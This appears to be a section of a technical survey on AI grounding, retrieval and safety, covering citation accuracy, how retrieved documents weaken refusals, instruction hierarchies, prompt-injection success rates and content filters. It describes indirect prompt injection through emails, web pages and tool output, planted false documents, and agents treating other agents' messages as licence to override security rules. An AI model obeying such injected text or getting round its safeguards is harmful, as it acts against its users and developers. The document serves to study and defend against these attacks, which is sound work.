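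The charity Full Fact used more ordinary questions in its later benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods on the sensitive civic topics. The most common faults included giving outdated figures and presenting rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

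TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes some of the errors. On 15 September 2026, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Several models correctly dated England's last major football trophy to 2025 on some days and wrongly to 2022 on others. Gemini answered that 12,210 migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of the year. It had apparently subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a running total of 14,526. Both figures and the subtraction were correct, but the total also included 1 August.

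A chatbot that can search doesn't always do so, and some of these outdated answers may have come from training data. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, has asked the companies to make their models check live, authoritative sources for facts that change.

### Medical citations

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' medical answers cite sources that don't support them. They asked several models 800 medical questions, split the answers into separate statements, and had another model compare each statement with its cited source, for about 58,000 pairs in total. That model agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors 88% of the time.

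When GPT-4o used web search, its cited sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The share of answers is higher because one unsupported statement is enough for an answer to count. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, 66% of answers would contain at least one, even with only three statements per answer. The actual share was lower, so the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers.

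These rates show that the links often would not help a reader verify an answer. They do not measure how often the model gave dangerous advice, because an unsupported statement may still be true.

### What search adds to the same model

Product tests can't show how much grounding helps unless they also include the same model without sources. In the legal study, GPT-4 is only a rough baseline, because the commercial tools may have used different models and instructions.

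In March 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions in its SimpleQA test correctly from memory, while a version adapted for web search answered 90% correctly. SimpleQA suits search well because its questions have short, fixed answers that people have already found online.

Search helped the same model very little on harder questions. *BrowseComp*, published by Wei and colleagues at OpenAI in April 2025, has 1,266 questions whose answers are difficult to find but easy to check. Browsing raised GPT-4o's score from 0.6% to 1.9%. Deep Research, an OpenAI product trained to search persistently, scored 51.5%. Newer models do much better than GPT-4o on such questions, so web access helps a model more if it is good at searching.

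A recent experiment removed the search step altogether. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, gave five small open models 1,000 harmless questions from an existing benchmark and supplied the documents themselves:

| | No documents | Documents with the answer | Useful and distracting documents mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.3% | 90.1% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% | 87.8% | 20.4% |
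| Ministral 3 8B | 4.2% | 84.4% | 28.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.6% | 91.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.6% | 82.4% | 24.1% |

Having the right document greatly improved the models' answers, but most of the gain disappeared when the useful material was limited and surrounded by distracting text. Larger models may do better under those conditions. Grounding would also help less with questions about common knowledge, because the models could answer hardly any of the questions tested here from memory.

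Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* tests models on several kinds of factual task. At its launch in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro (since superseded) had the highest overall score, 68.8%. It scored 83.8% on questions for which it could search the web, 76.4% on questions from memory, and 69.0% on requests to answer from a supplied document. The lower document score is not evidence that documents made the model less accurate, because the tasks use different questions and a long answer in the document task fails if it contains even one claim that the document does not support.

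Ordinary questions produce far lower error rates. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI tested models with browsing on prompts representative of actual ChatGPT traffic. Another model with web access graded the answers. GPT-5 with extended reasoning made at least one major factual error in 4.8% of answers, compared with 22% for the older reasoning model o3. Both models could browse, so the improvement came from the model or from how well it searched.

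The 4.8% and the EBU's 20% are both rates of major factual errors, but the EBU asked only about news, tested free products, and used journalists instead of a model to find the mistakes. A company can't take its own product's error rate from either figure. It has to sample its users' questions and decide which errors matter.

### False and planted sources

A grounded model often repeats errors in its sources, even when it would have answered correctly without them. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou altered the facts in passages for more than 1,200 questions and tested six leading models. When a model could answer correctly on its own, it still gave the passage's wrong answer more than 60% of the time. The models were less likely to repeat an altered fact if it was wildly implausible. Small errors are thus more likely to end up in the answer, and readers are also less likely to spot them.

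Someone who can add documents to the collection a system searches can make it give false answers. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng, Wang and Jia (2024) planted five false texts for each targeted question in collections of millions of texts. The models then gave the intended false answer about 90% of the time. A large collection offers little protection because a search returns only the few texts that best match the question. But the 90% applies only to questions the attacker chose in advance, and the application's other answers would stay mostly the same.

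Anyone can publish false information on the open web. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly tests whether ten leading chatbots repeat false claims from the news. In August 2025 they did so in 35% of tests, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard linked the rise to web search, which had led the chatbots to answer questions they used to decline. The share they declined fell from 31% to zero.

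The same figures imply that the share of tests in which a chatbot answered and avoided the falsehood rose from 51% to 65%. Search therefore produced more good answers and more false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with no answer.

A source can also be slanted without being false. The chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times in 35% of their answers to Forum AI's foreign policy questions.

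### Whether grounding makes a model safer

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that most of the models tested were more likely to help with a crime when they answered from an encyclopaedia.

Researchers put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first with no documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. They used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, to identify unsafe answers. With documents, eight of the 11 models gave markedly more unsafe answers. Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Results were similar whether the models were told to use only the documents or allowed to use their own knowledge too.

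The obvious explanation is that Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, but the researchers judged only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs to be unsafe. The rates for harmless sets were still higher than without documents for most models:

| Share of answers that were unsafe | No documents | Harmless documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
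| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

About four in five of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers came when it was given harmless documents, because those documents were much more common. Gemma probably appeared safe only because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22% of the questions in a test of harmless questions and was much less accurate than the other models.

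In some cases a model put harmless material to harmful use, such as by turning an explanation of climate change denial into a speech promoting it. In others it added harmful details it had learned in training. An and colleagues suspect that these failures occur because requests to summarise documents differ from those in a model's safety training, a weakness that attackers also exploit by using unfamiliar wording.

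The study's design may exaggerate the effect of harmless documents in two ways. The prompts with documents also had different instructions from the prompts without them, so the documents may not account for the whole change. And a paragraph counted as unsafe only if both automated judges flagged it, so some of the "harmless" sets may have contained information useful to someone planning harm.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser controlled the documents more tightly in September 2026. They wrote harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, and tested the same five small models with the article that contains the answer, with articles on the same topic that don't, and with unrelated articles. This table gives the share of 346 harmful questions that each model answered correctly:

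| | No documents | Article with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

An article containing the answer greatly weakened every model's restraint, while articles that were only on the same topic mostly did not. When three automated judges rated the answers for harm, same-topic articles clearly raised the ratings only for Qwen, with a slight rise for Phi-4. All five models were safest when given unrelated articles, so a longer prompt does not by itself weaken refusals.

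Some of that safety is accidental, because a model given unrelated articles often replied that they didn't contain the information, without objecting to the request. It may well answer once somebody adds the right article.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested only requests for facts and left out requests to write harmful content. A model can write a misleading speech without finding any particular fact in the documents, which was one way harmless documents led to harmful answers in the earlier study.

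Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave eight open models 320 harmful requests, with and without a relevant web page. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Adding a relevant page raised the share of answers that scored 3 or more from 28.7% to 47.1%. The 47.1% figure covers pages of every kind, including some that directly encouraged the behaviour. With pages that argued against the behaviour or warned of its danger, the average score still rose from 1.80 to 2.25. With irrelevant pages, it was 1.72.

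So a developer can't solve the problem by choosing only responsible sources, and discarding relevant pages would defeat the purpose of retrieval. Summarising the pages did not remove the effect either. Having the model fetch the page before it received the harmful request helped somewhat. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less likely to refuse a request once it has begun to carry it out.

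The effect is much smaller in some commercial models. With pages that opposed the harmful behaviour, average scores rose by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models. Some of these systems refused nearly everything without a page, so even a small rise means a few requests got through.

All of those commercial models are now old. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. The closest evidence on newer ones comes from *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), which placed GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna inside software agents for scientific work. These agents give a model tools and instructions as well as information, so the results reflect more than the effect of retrieval.

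An automated attack that kept revising its requests succeeded against GPT-5.5 2% of the time when the model was used alone and 60% of the time inside each of two chemistry agents. For GPT-5.2, one of the same agents lowered the success rate from 56% to 36%. Without the attack, GPT-6-Luna rarely gave harmful answers to the requests, either alone (2.7%) or inside an agent for drug research (1.3%). Each result under attack comes from a single run of 50 requests, but a change from one success to 30 is too large to be chance. A model's own safety score can therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in an application, even for a recent model, and the application may be more or less safe than the score suggests.

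Instructions to behave safely are easy to add but have a weak effect. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that models refused fewer harmful requests on all four benchmarks once they could retrieve information, and that a safety prompt reversed only part of the decline.

Training may work better. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that training a search agent only to be useful made it more harmful. They then rewarded safe search queries as well as safe and useful answers. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut harmful output by more than 90% on three sets of test requests, and the agent still answered ordinary questions about as well as one trained only for usefulness.

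## System messages and the ranking of instructions

A system message is one of the easiest safeguards to add, since a developer can write it in an afternoon and change it without retraining the model. Its main weakness is that it is only partly effective. In the retrieval experiments, an instruction to behave safely restored only some of the refusals that agents had lost. The model processes such an instruction together with the rest of the prompt, and other text there can outweigh it.

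### What goes into a system message

Microsoft recommends describing the model's job, users, tools, scope and tone, then the format of its answers. After that come examples of how to handle difficult requests, and rules for the risks the developer has identified. An invented system message for a furniture shop might read:

> You are the support assistant for an online furniture shop. You help customers with orders, deliveries and returns. Take facts only from the help articles and order records supplied. If they don't contain the answer, say so and offer to contact a member of staff. Answer in plain English, in under 120 words. For example, if a customer asks for an earlier delivery, give the date on record and explain how to request a change. Never promise a refund. Explain the returns policy and offer to pass the request on. If you have to decline, do so in one sentence and mention what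 you can help with.

Microsoft's *Safety system message templates* supplies ready-made wording for common risks. If a user asks for copyrighted text, for example, the model should politely refuse and offer a short summary. Microsoft advises developers to add one component at a time and to avoid contradictions, such as asking for answers that are both comprehensive and brief. Some templates vary by model. For content about disability, Microsoft lists three rules for GPT-5 and eleven for Llama 4, so a developer who switches models may need to rewrite the message.

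Microsoft suggests testing a system message with an ordinary request, a request close to the limits, and an attempt to get around the rules. One test of each kind is too few to show how often a rule fails. If the model refuses too much, the developer should remove rules that don't apply. If unsafe content still appears, the developer should tighten the limits and add filters. Microsoft warns that hostile prompts can bypass even a well-written system message.

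### One stream of text

The application labels each part of the prompt as coming from the system, the user or a tool. But the model receives them as one sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where each part begins. Nothing in the usual design prevents a sentence in a retrieved web page from affecting the answer as much as a sentence in the system message, so the model has to learn from training that the markers indicate different levels of authority.

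Comparing prompt injection with SQL injection can mislead. A developer can fix SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's text separately, so that the text never runs as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" of this kind inside a prompt.

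Prompt injection exploits the missing boundary. In direct prompt injection, the user types the unauthorised instruction, for example to make the furniture assistant promise a refund. In indirect prompt injection, the instruction is in outside material that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a product review. The user is usually the victim and may never see the instruction. A jailbreak instead targets the model's safety training, and it need not contradict anything in the system message.

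### Teaching a model to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed training OpenAI's models to prioritize the system message over user messages, and user messages over text from tools. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car sales assistant should answer in Spanish if a customer asks, but should not agree to sell a car for $1.

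For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, between the system message and the user's message. They then trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it had no other way to proceed. To produce indirect injections, they rewarded another model for writing text that misled the model being trained, and inserted that text into search results.

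The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this ranking of instructions. Defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although they had left jailbreaks out of the training data. Describing the ranking in a system message without training the model on it worked much less well. The trained model also refused more harmless requests on two tests, one of which used innocent questions about the system message.

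OpenAI later added a rank for developers, between the system message (which OpenAI itself writes in this scheme) and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the answers that satisfy the instructions from the source with rank i. Starting from the top,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any answer is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

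Suppose the developer requires English and the user asks for under 50 words. The model can follow both instructions, so it should answer in English in under 50 words. If the user instead asks for French only, no answer can satisfy both instructions, and the user's instruction has no effect.

Read literally, the formula has two problems. It makes the model discard a user's whole message if one part conflicts, whereas *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reject only the conflicting part and still help with the rest. The formula also permits many injections. If a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the two instructions don't conflict because the assistant can do both. To prevent this, a model must learn that an email has no authority to give it tasks.

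Wallace and colleagues handled this by treating every instruction found while browsing as unauthorised. That rule becomes awkward when a user asks an agent to follow the set-up steps in a file. The agent then has to work out how much authority the user has passed on, and it can get this wrong. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some agents took messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

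Adding ranks gives the model more relationships to learn, because n ranks form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. OpenAI's four ranks form six. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks, with separate ones for the platform's rules and each user's settings, and so must cover ten pairs. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) instead attaches a number to each instruction and has the model compare the numbers. This allows any number of ranks, but the application must stop outsiders from writing such numbers into their own text.

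### What the training rewards

Using AI judges as the source of reward can teach a model to wrongly rank the user above the system message. According to *IF-RewardBench* (2026), AI judges comparing two answers tend to prefer one that follows the user and breaks the system message. On a group of test cases with frequent conflicts between the two, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing.

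*HIPO* (2026) therefore trains the model to serve the user as well as possible while keeping compliance with the system message above a required level. If compliance falls below that level, the algorithm gives it more weight. This kind of constraint normally applies to average compliance, so individual answers can still violate the system message.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI used rules that a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN or always including a certain word, so they needed no judges. During training, an attacking model wrote a conflicting message, tested it on the model being trained, and revised it based on the result. The model being trained earned a reward only if its answer passed the program's check. Some tasks allowed the model to reveal a password, and refusing counted as failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, the average score for handling harmless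 requests fell from 95% to 83%.

The results for GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the system message over the user | 84% | 95% |
| Obeys the developer over the user | 83% | 95% |
| Obeys the system message over the developer | 86% | 86% |
| Resists injections, OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Resists injections, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
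| Preferred to the older model o1 in chat | 71% | 66% |

The perfect score came from a fixed set of attacks. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the model on the training tasks, with a bounty for success and the chance to refine each attempt. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. When the researchers trained another model to attack the trained model, its success rate kept rising as it learned.

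Chen and colleagues, at NVIDIA and the University of California, Berkeley, found that the training sets published by OpenAI and NVIDIA lacked one type of conflict. Those sets mostly contained conflicts between two restrictions, or between a restriction and a task. The new examples contain conflicts between two whole tasks. For example, the system message might tell the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user's message tells it to swap capitals and small letters in the system message. The correct answer is the user's message, unchanged, inside the tags. People don't normally use chatbots this way, but the exercise teaches a model to treat lower-ranked text as material to work on.

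They trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B, on 9,544 such pairs using direct preference optimisation. They divided each model's score on tasks with a conflict by its score on the same tasks without one. On realistic tests unlike the training data, this ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma, while ordinary performance changed by less than two points on average. They did not test attackers who adapt to the trained models, and the earlier perfect score proved least meaningful against attackers of this kind.

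### Harmless conflicts

Attack tests measure a model's ability to detect tricks together with its ability to tell which instruction ranks higher. Conflicts between harmless instructions test only the second ability. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models 1,200 tasks in which the system message and the user's message contained incompatible formatting instructions. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences and the user's message fewer than five.

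When given only one of these demands, the models met it 75–91% of the time. When the demands conflicted, they followed the system message in only 10–46% of answers, depending on the model. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised GPT-4o's rate to 64% on the simpler prompts. Larger models did not reliably do better, and most answers didn't mention the conflict. Following the user on length does little harm, and arguably a good assistant should. But if a model ignores the system message on something this simple, a developer can't rely on a system message to make it keep a secret.

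All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones do much better. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, ran 2,323 conflicts through 32 model configurations, five times each. On average, the models kept to the system message against the user 84.6% of the time, and to the user's task against text from a tool 69.6% of the time. The table shows five models and the average. In the last two columns, the system message either gave no warning about text from tools or gave a detailed one:

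| | System over user | User over tool, no warning | User over tool, detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 31.0% | 88.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 56.0% | 75.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 63.4% | 76.2% |

Adding a paragraph of warning to the system message nearly tripled Grok's score but didn't improve Qwen's. A developer therefore can't rely on general advice to know whether a better system message will help, and has to test it on the chosen model. Grok's results show that a model can be good at obeying the system message over the user and still be easy to mislead through a web page.

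Wording also mattered when users' requests conflicted with a rule. On a set of comparable direct requests, adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance with it from 78.3% to 93.2%. The score fell to 85.0% when the researchers also prescribed a particular refusal, but models may not have broken the rule more often, because they now had to give that refusal as well as keep the rule.

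The models resisted instructions to take harmful actions better than instructions to make apparently minor changes. They refused to close other customers' support tickets 94% of the time, but kept to the right language only 46% of the time when text from a tool contained an instruction to switch. When that text contained an instruction to misreport the information it came with, they reported the information accurately only 45% of the time. A grounded answer can therefore also be wrong when its source contains the right fact along with an instruction to misstate it.

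McCauley and colleagues work for HiddenLayer, an AI security company, so they have a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. But their test is probably lenient, because they use fixed templates and don't revise attacks that fail.

### How often injections succeed

Attackers revise failed attempts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Second Key Update*, a November supplement to the International AI Safety Report, that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten tries. The estimate is based on results developers reported for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and the attackers' success rate fell over that period.

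The update also cites a public competition that produced over 60,000 successful attacks. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, so roughly 3% of attempts succeeded. The organisers report higher average success rates, evidently calculated another way, with a large gap between direct injection (5.7%) and indirect injection (27.1%).

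A later competition tested only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by a team from the security firm Gray Swan, Meta and other organisations, reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Every model had failures, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked on several families of models, so switching supplier may not help against them.

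An attack that rarely succeeds on one attempt can succeed often when the attacker keeps trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from Gray Swan's benchmark of very strong attacks. The success rate against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% with ten and over 99% with 100. In some situations, the attacks evidently kept failing however often they were repeated.

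Whether an attack succeeds can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. The model had scored 100% against text from tools in the HiddenLayer test, so a perfect score against fixed attacks is very weak evidence that a model will resist determined attackers.

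Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 contains the lowest rates so far. It uses a newer benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and replaced an older one on which Claude models had almost reached the maximum score. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

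| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

These figures aren't comparable with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5, which came from different attacks. The comparison between companies also comes from the company that ranked first in it. Still, the same attacks worked less than half as often against Opus 5 as against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, while their success rate against OpenAI's models barely changed between versions.

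Models have been particularly vulnerable to prompt injection in browsers. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.8 had a success rate of about 31% in a browser before safeguards took effect, compared with 7% per attempt in a coding environment. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks in 129 browser test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real situations, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2%.

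Tests of OpenAI's models show the same split between direct and indirect attacks as the 2025 competition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks through the chat and higher rates for those through tools and outside content.

### Whether developers can solve it

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the agency's warning that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and that defenders should concentrate on reducing its impact. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* adds the agency's advice to treat a model as a "confusable deputy". The phrase adapts an old computer security term for a program that has legitimate powers and can be tricked into misusing them. Developers should therefore assume that some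 injections will succeed and restrict what the model can reach and do.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) similarly cites a finding by the National Institute of Standards and Technology and others that no AI system can be fully secured. Developers mostly agree. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% attack success rate in Anthropic's testing as a meaningful risk.

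The results for Opus 5 weaken the most pessimistic reading of the NCSC's argument. A model can learn to rank instructions well enough to defeat nearly all the attacks in a demanding test, even though its design doesn't separate instructions from data. But the NCSC's argument was about guarantees, and training doesn't guarantee that a model will always rank instructions correctly. Indirect injection also makes attacks easy to repeat, because an attacker can plant one instruction where many agents will read it. Opus 5 failed on 0.2% of single attempts in the benchmark. At that rate, an instruction on a page that 10,000 agents visit would take control of about 20 of them.

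## Filters on inputs and outputs

A model trained to refuse requests or rank instructions can still make mistakes. A filter works separately from the model, so an attacker has to get past both.

### From a policy to a decision

Building a filter starts with a written policy that lists categories of harm, such as violence or self-harm. The developer then needs examples of text inside and outside each category, which people can label or a language model can write. Training on these examples produces a classifier that gives each new text a score, often between 0 and 1, for each category. Finally, the developer sets a threshold and decides what the application does with text that scores above it.

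OpenAI's free moderation service does most of this filtering for other companies. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the service accepts text and images and returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category. It doesn't classify audio. OpenAI's *Moderation* suggests using the overall flag for a first decision and the scores for logs or human review. It also warns that a refusal can set off the flag, presumably because it often mentions the harm.

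Developers can set their own thresholds on these scores. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* shows how to do this in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for writing rules around a model. In its example, the application refuses if OpenAI flags the text or if the violence score is above 0.5. Mozilla.ai offers a similar tool, and its guide, *openai moderation guardrail*, recommends a lower threshold for developers who want to block borderline content that OpenAI doesn't flag.

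Moderation scores block nothing unless the application acts on them. When a developer requests scores along with an answer, the model still writes the answer, and OpenAI tells developers to check the scores before showing it to anyone. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring a filter's decision in their SAFESHIELD system. The system stopped 81.5% of 200 harmful requests when a rejection at the input ended processing, but only 54.0% when it recorded the same rejections and continued.

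### Choosing the threshold

Suppose an application receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will stop 950 harmful requests and miss 50. It will also block 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are harmless.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harm. The second column assumes, for illustration, that the higher threshold catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

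| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 950 | 800 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of blocked requests that were harmful | 9% | 44% |

The higher threshold lets through 150 more harmful requests and blocks about 9,000 fewer harmless ones. That trade is probably worth making for a filter against insults, but not for one against instructions for making weapons.

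A developer can avoid some of this trade-off by sending flagged requests to a slower, more accurate filter rather than blocking them all. A false alarm from the first filter then uses some extra computation instead of annoying a user, so that filter can have a low threshold.

Researchers often compare filters by their F1 score:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of harmful texts the filter catches, FP the number of harmless texts it flags, and FN the number of harmful texts it misses. On a test with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the filter with the lower threshold would have an F1 score of 0.97, but on the million requests above its score would be 0.16. A high F1 score on a test set full of harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a product's users will get.

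### What filters check and what they cost

An input filter can stop a request before the model processes it, but it has to judge the request without seeing the answer. An output filter checks the answer itself, but it may miss harm that is clear only when the answer is read with the question. It also has to either check the answer as the model writes it or make the user wait until the check is finished. Groundedness checkers are output filters too, but they compare an answer with its sources instead of with a policy.

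An input filter can save a lot of time. SAFESHIELD averaged 0.3 seconds per request on 400 harmful prompts because it rejected most of them at the start. Without its input check, the average rose to 4.0 seconds and the attack success rate rose from 0.25% to 6.75%. Removing only the output checks left the success rate at 0.25%, but the test consisted mainly of harmful requests that an input filter could recognise.

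A pattern rule, which looks for specific words or phrases, takes almost no time to run. Moderation services require a call to another company's servers. Open guard models are language models that a developer can download and run as filters. For example, Meta's Llama Guard labels requests and answers according to a list of harms. WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, also identifies whether an answer is a refusal.

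Some newer guard models write out their reasoning before they give a label. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, compared several of these models on nine public benchmarks, with F1 scores out of 100:

| Guard model | F1 on requests | F1 on answers | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 68.8 | 65.1 | 29 ms |
| WildGuard | 77.8 | 77.9 | 74 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, lenient setting | 83.7 | 79.1 | 64 ms |
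| GuardReasoner-8B, which reasons first | 81.0 | 81.0 | 792 ms |
| REALGUARD-8B | 82.8 | 81.6 | 57 ms |

GuardReasoner is slow because it writes an average of 269 tokens of reasoning for each text. Using it to check both the request and the answer could add more than a second and a half to a conversation turn, and it is no more accurate than the best faster models. REALGUARD, which Liu and colleagues built, reasons through internal states instead of words and writes an explanation only when an auditor asks for one.

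Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, also observe that guard models with reasoning do not consistently outperform those without it. They trained versions of the same model with and without reasoning on three datasets and tested each version on all three. With ordinary training, adding simple reasoning lowered the F1 score in all nine pairings of training and test dataset.

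Their explanation is that ordinary training gives every token the same weight, so the one-word label has very little effect compared with a long passage of reasoning. When they weighted the label separately, the reasoning version beat the original version without reasoning in seven of the nine combinations. But they didn't apply this weighting to the version without reasoning, so some of the gain may come from the weighting alone.

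In the same study, OpenAI's moderation service had F1 scores of 37.8, 12.1 and 61.4 on the three test sets. Llama Guard 3-8B scored 77.3 and 76.8 on the first two. Part of the gap may be due to different policies, since a service that looks for violent or sexual content will miss requests labelled harmful for other reasons. A developer should therefore compare a filter's list of harms with the product's own policy before looking at its scores.

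### Classifiers trained from a constitution

Anthropic built filters for the narrower purpose of stopping people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first version worked.

As in Constitutional AI, the policy is a written constitution, which covers both permitted and forbidden content. The example for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers in every category. The researchers then translate, reword and disguise these examples so that the classifiers learn to recognize the same content in different forms. They also add ordinary harmless conversations to reduce false alarms.

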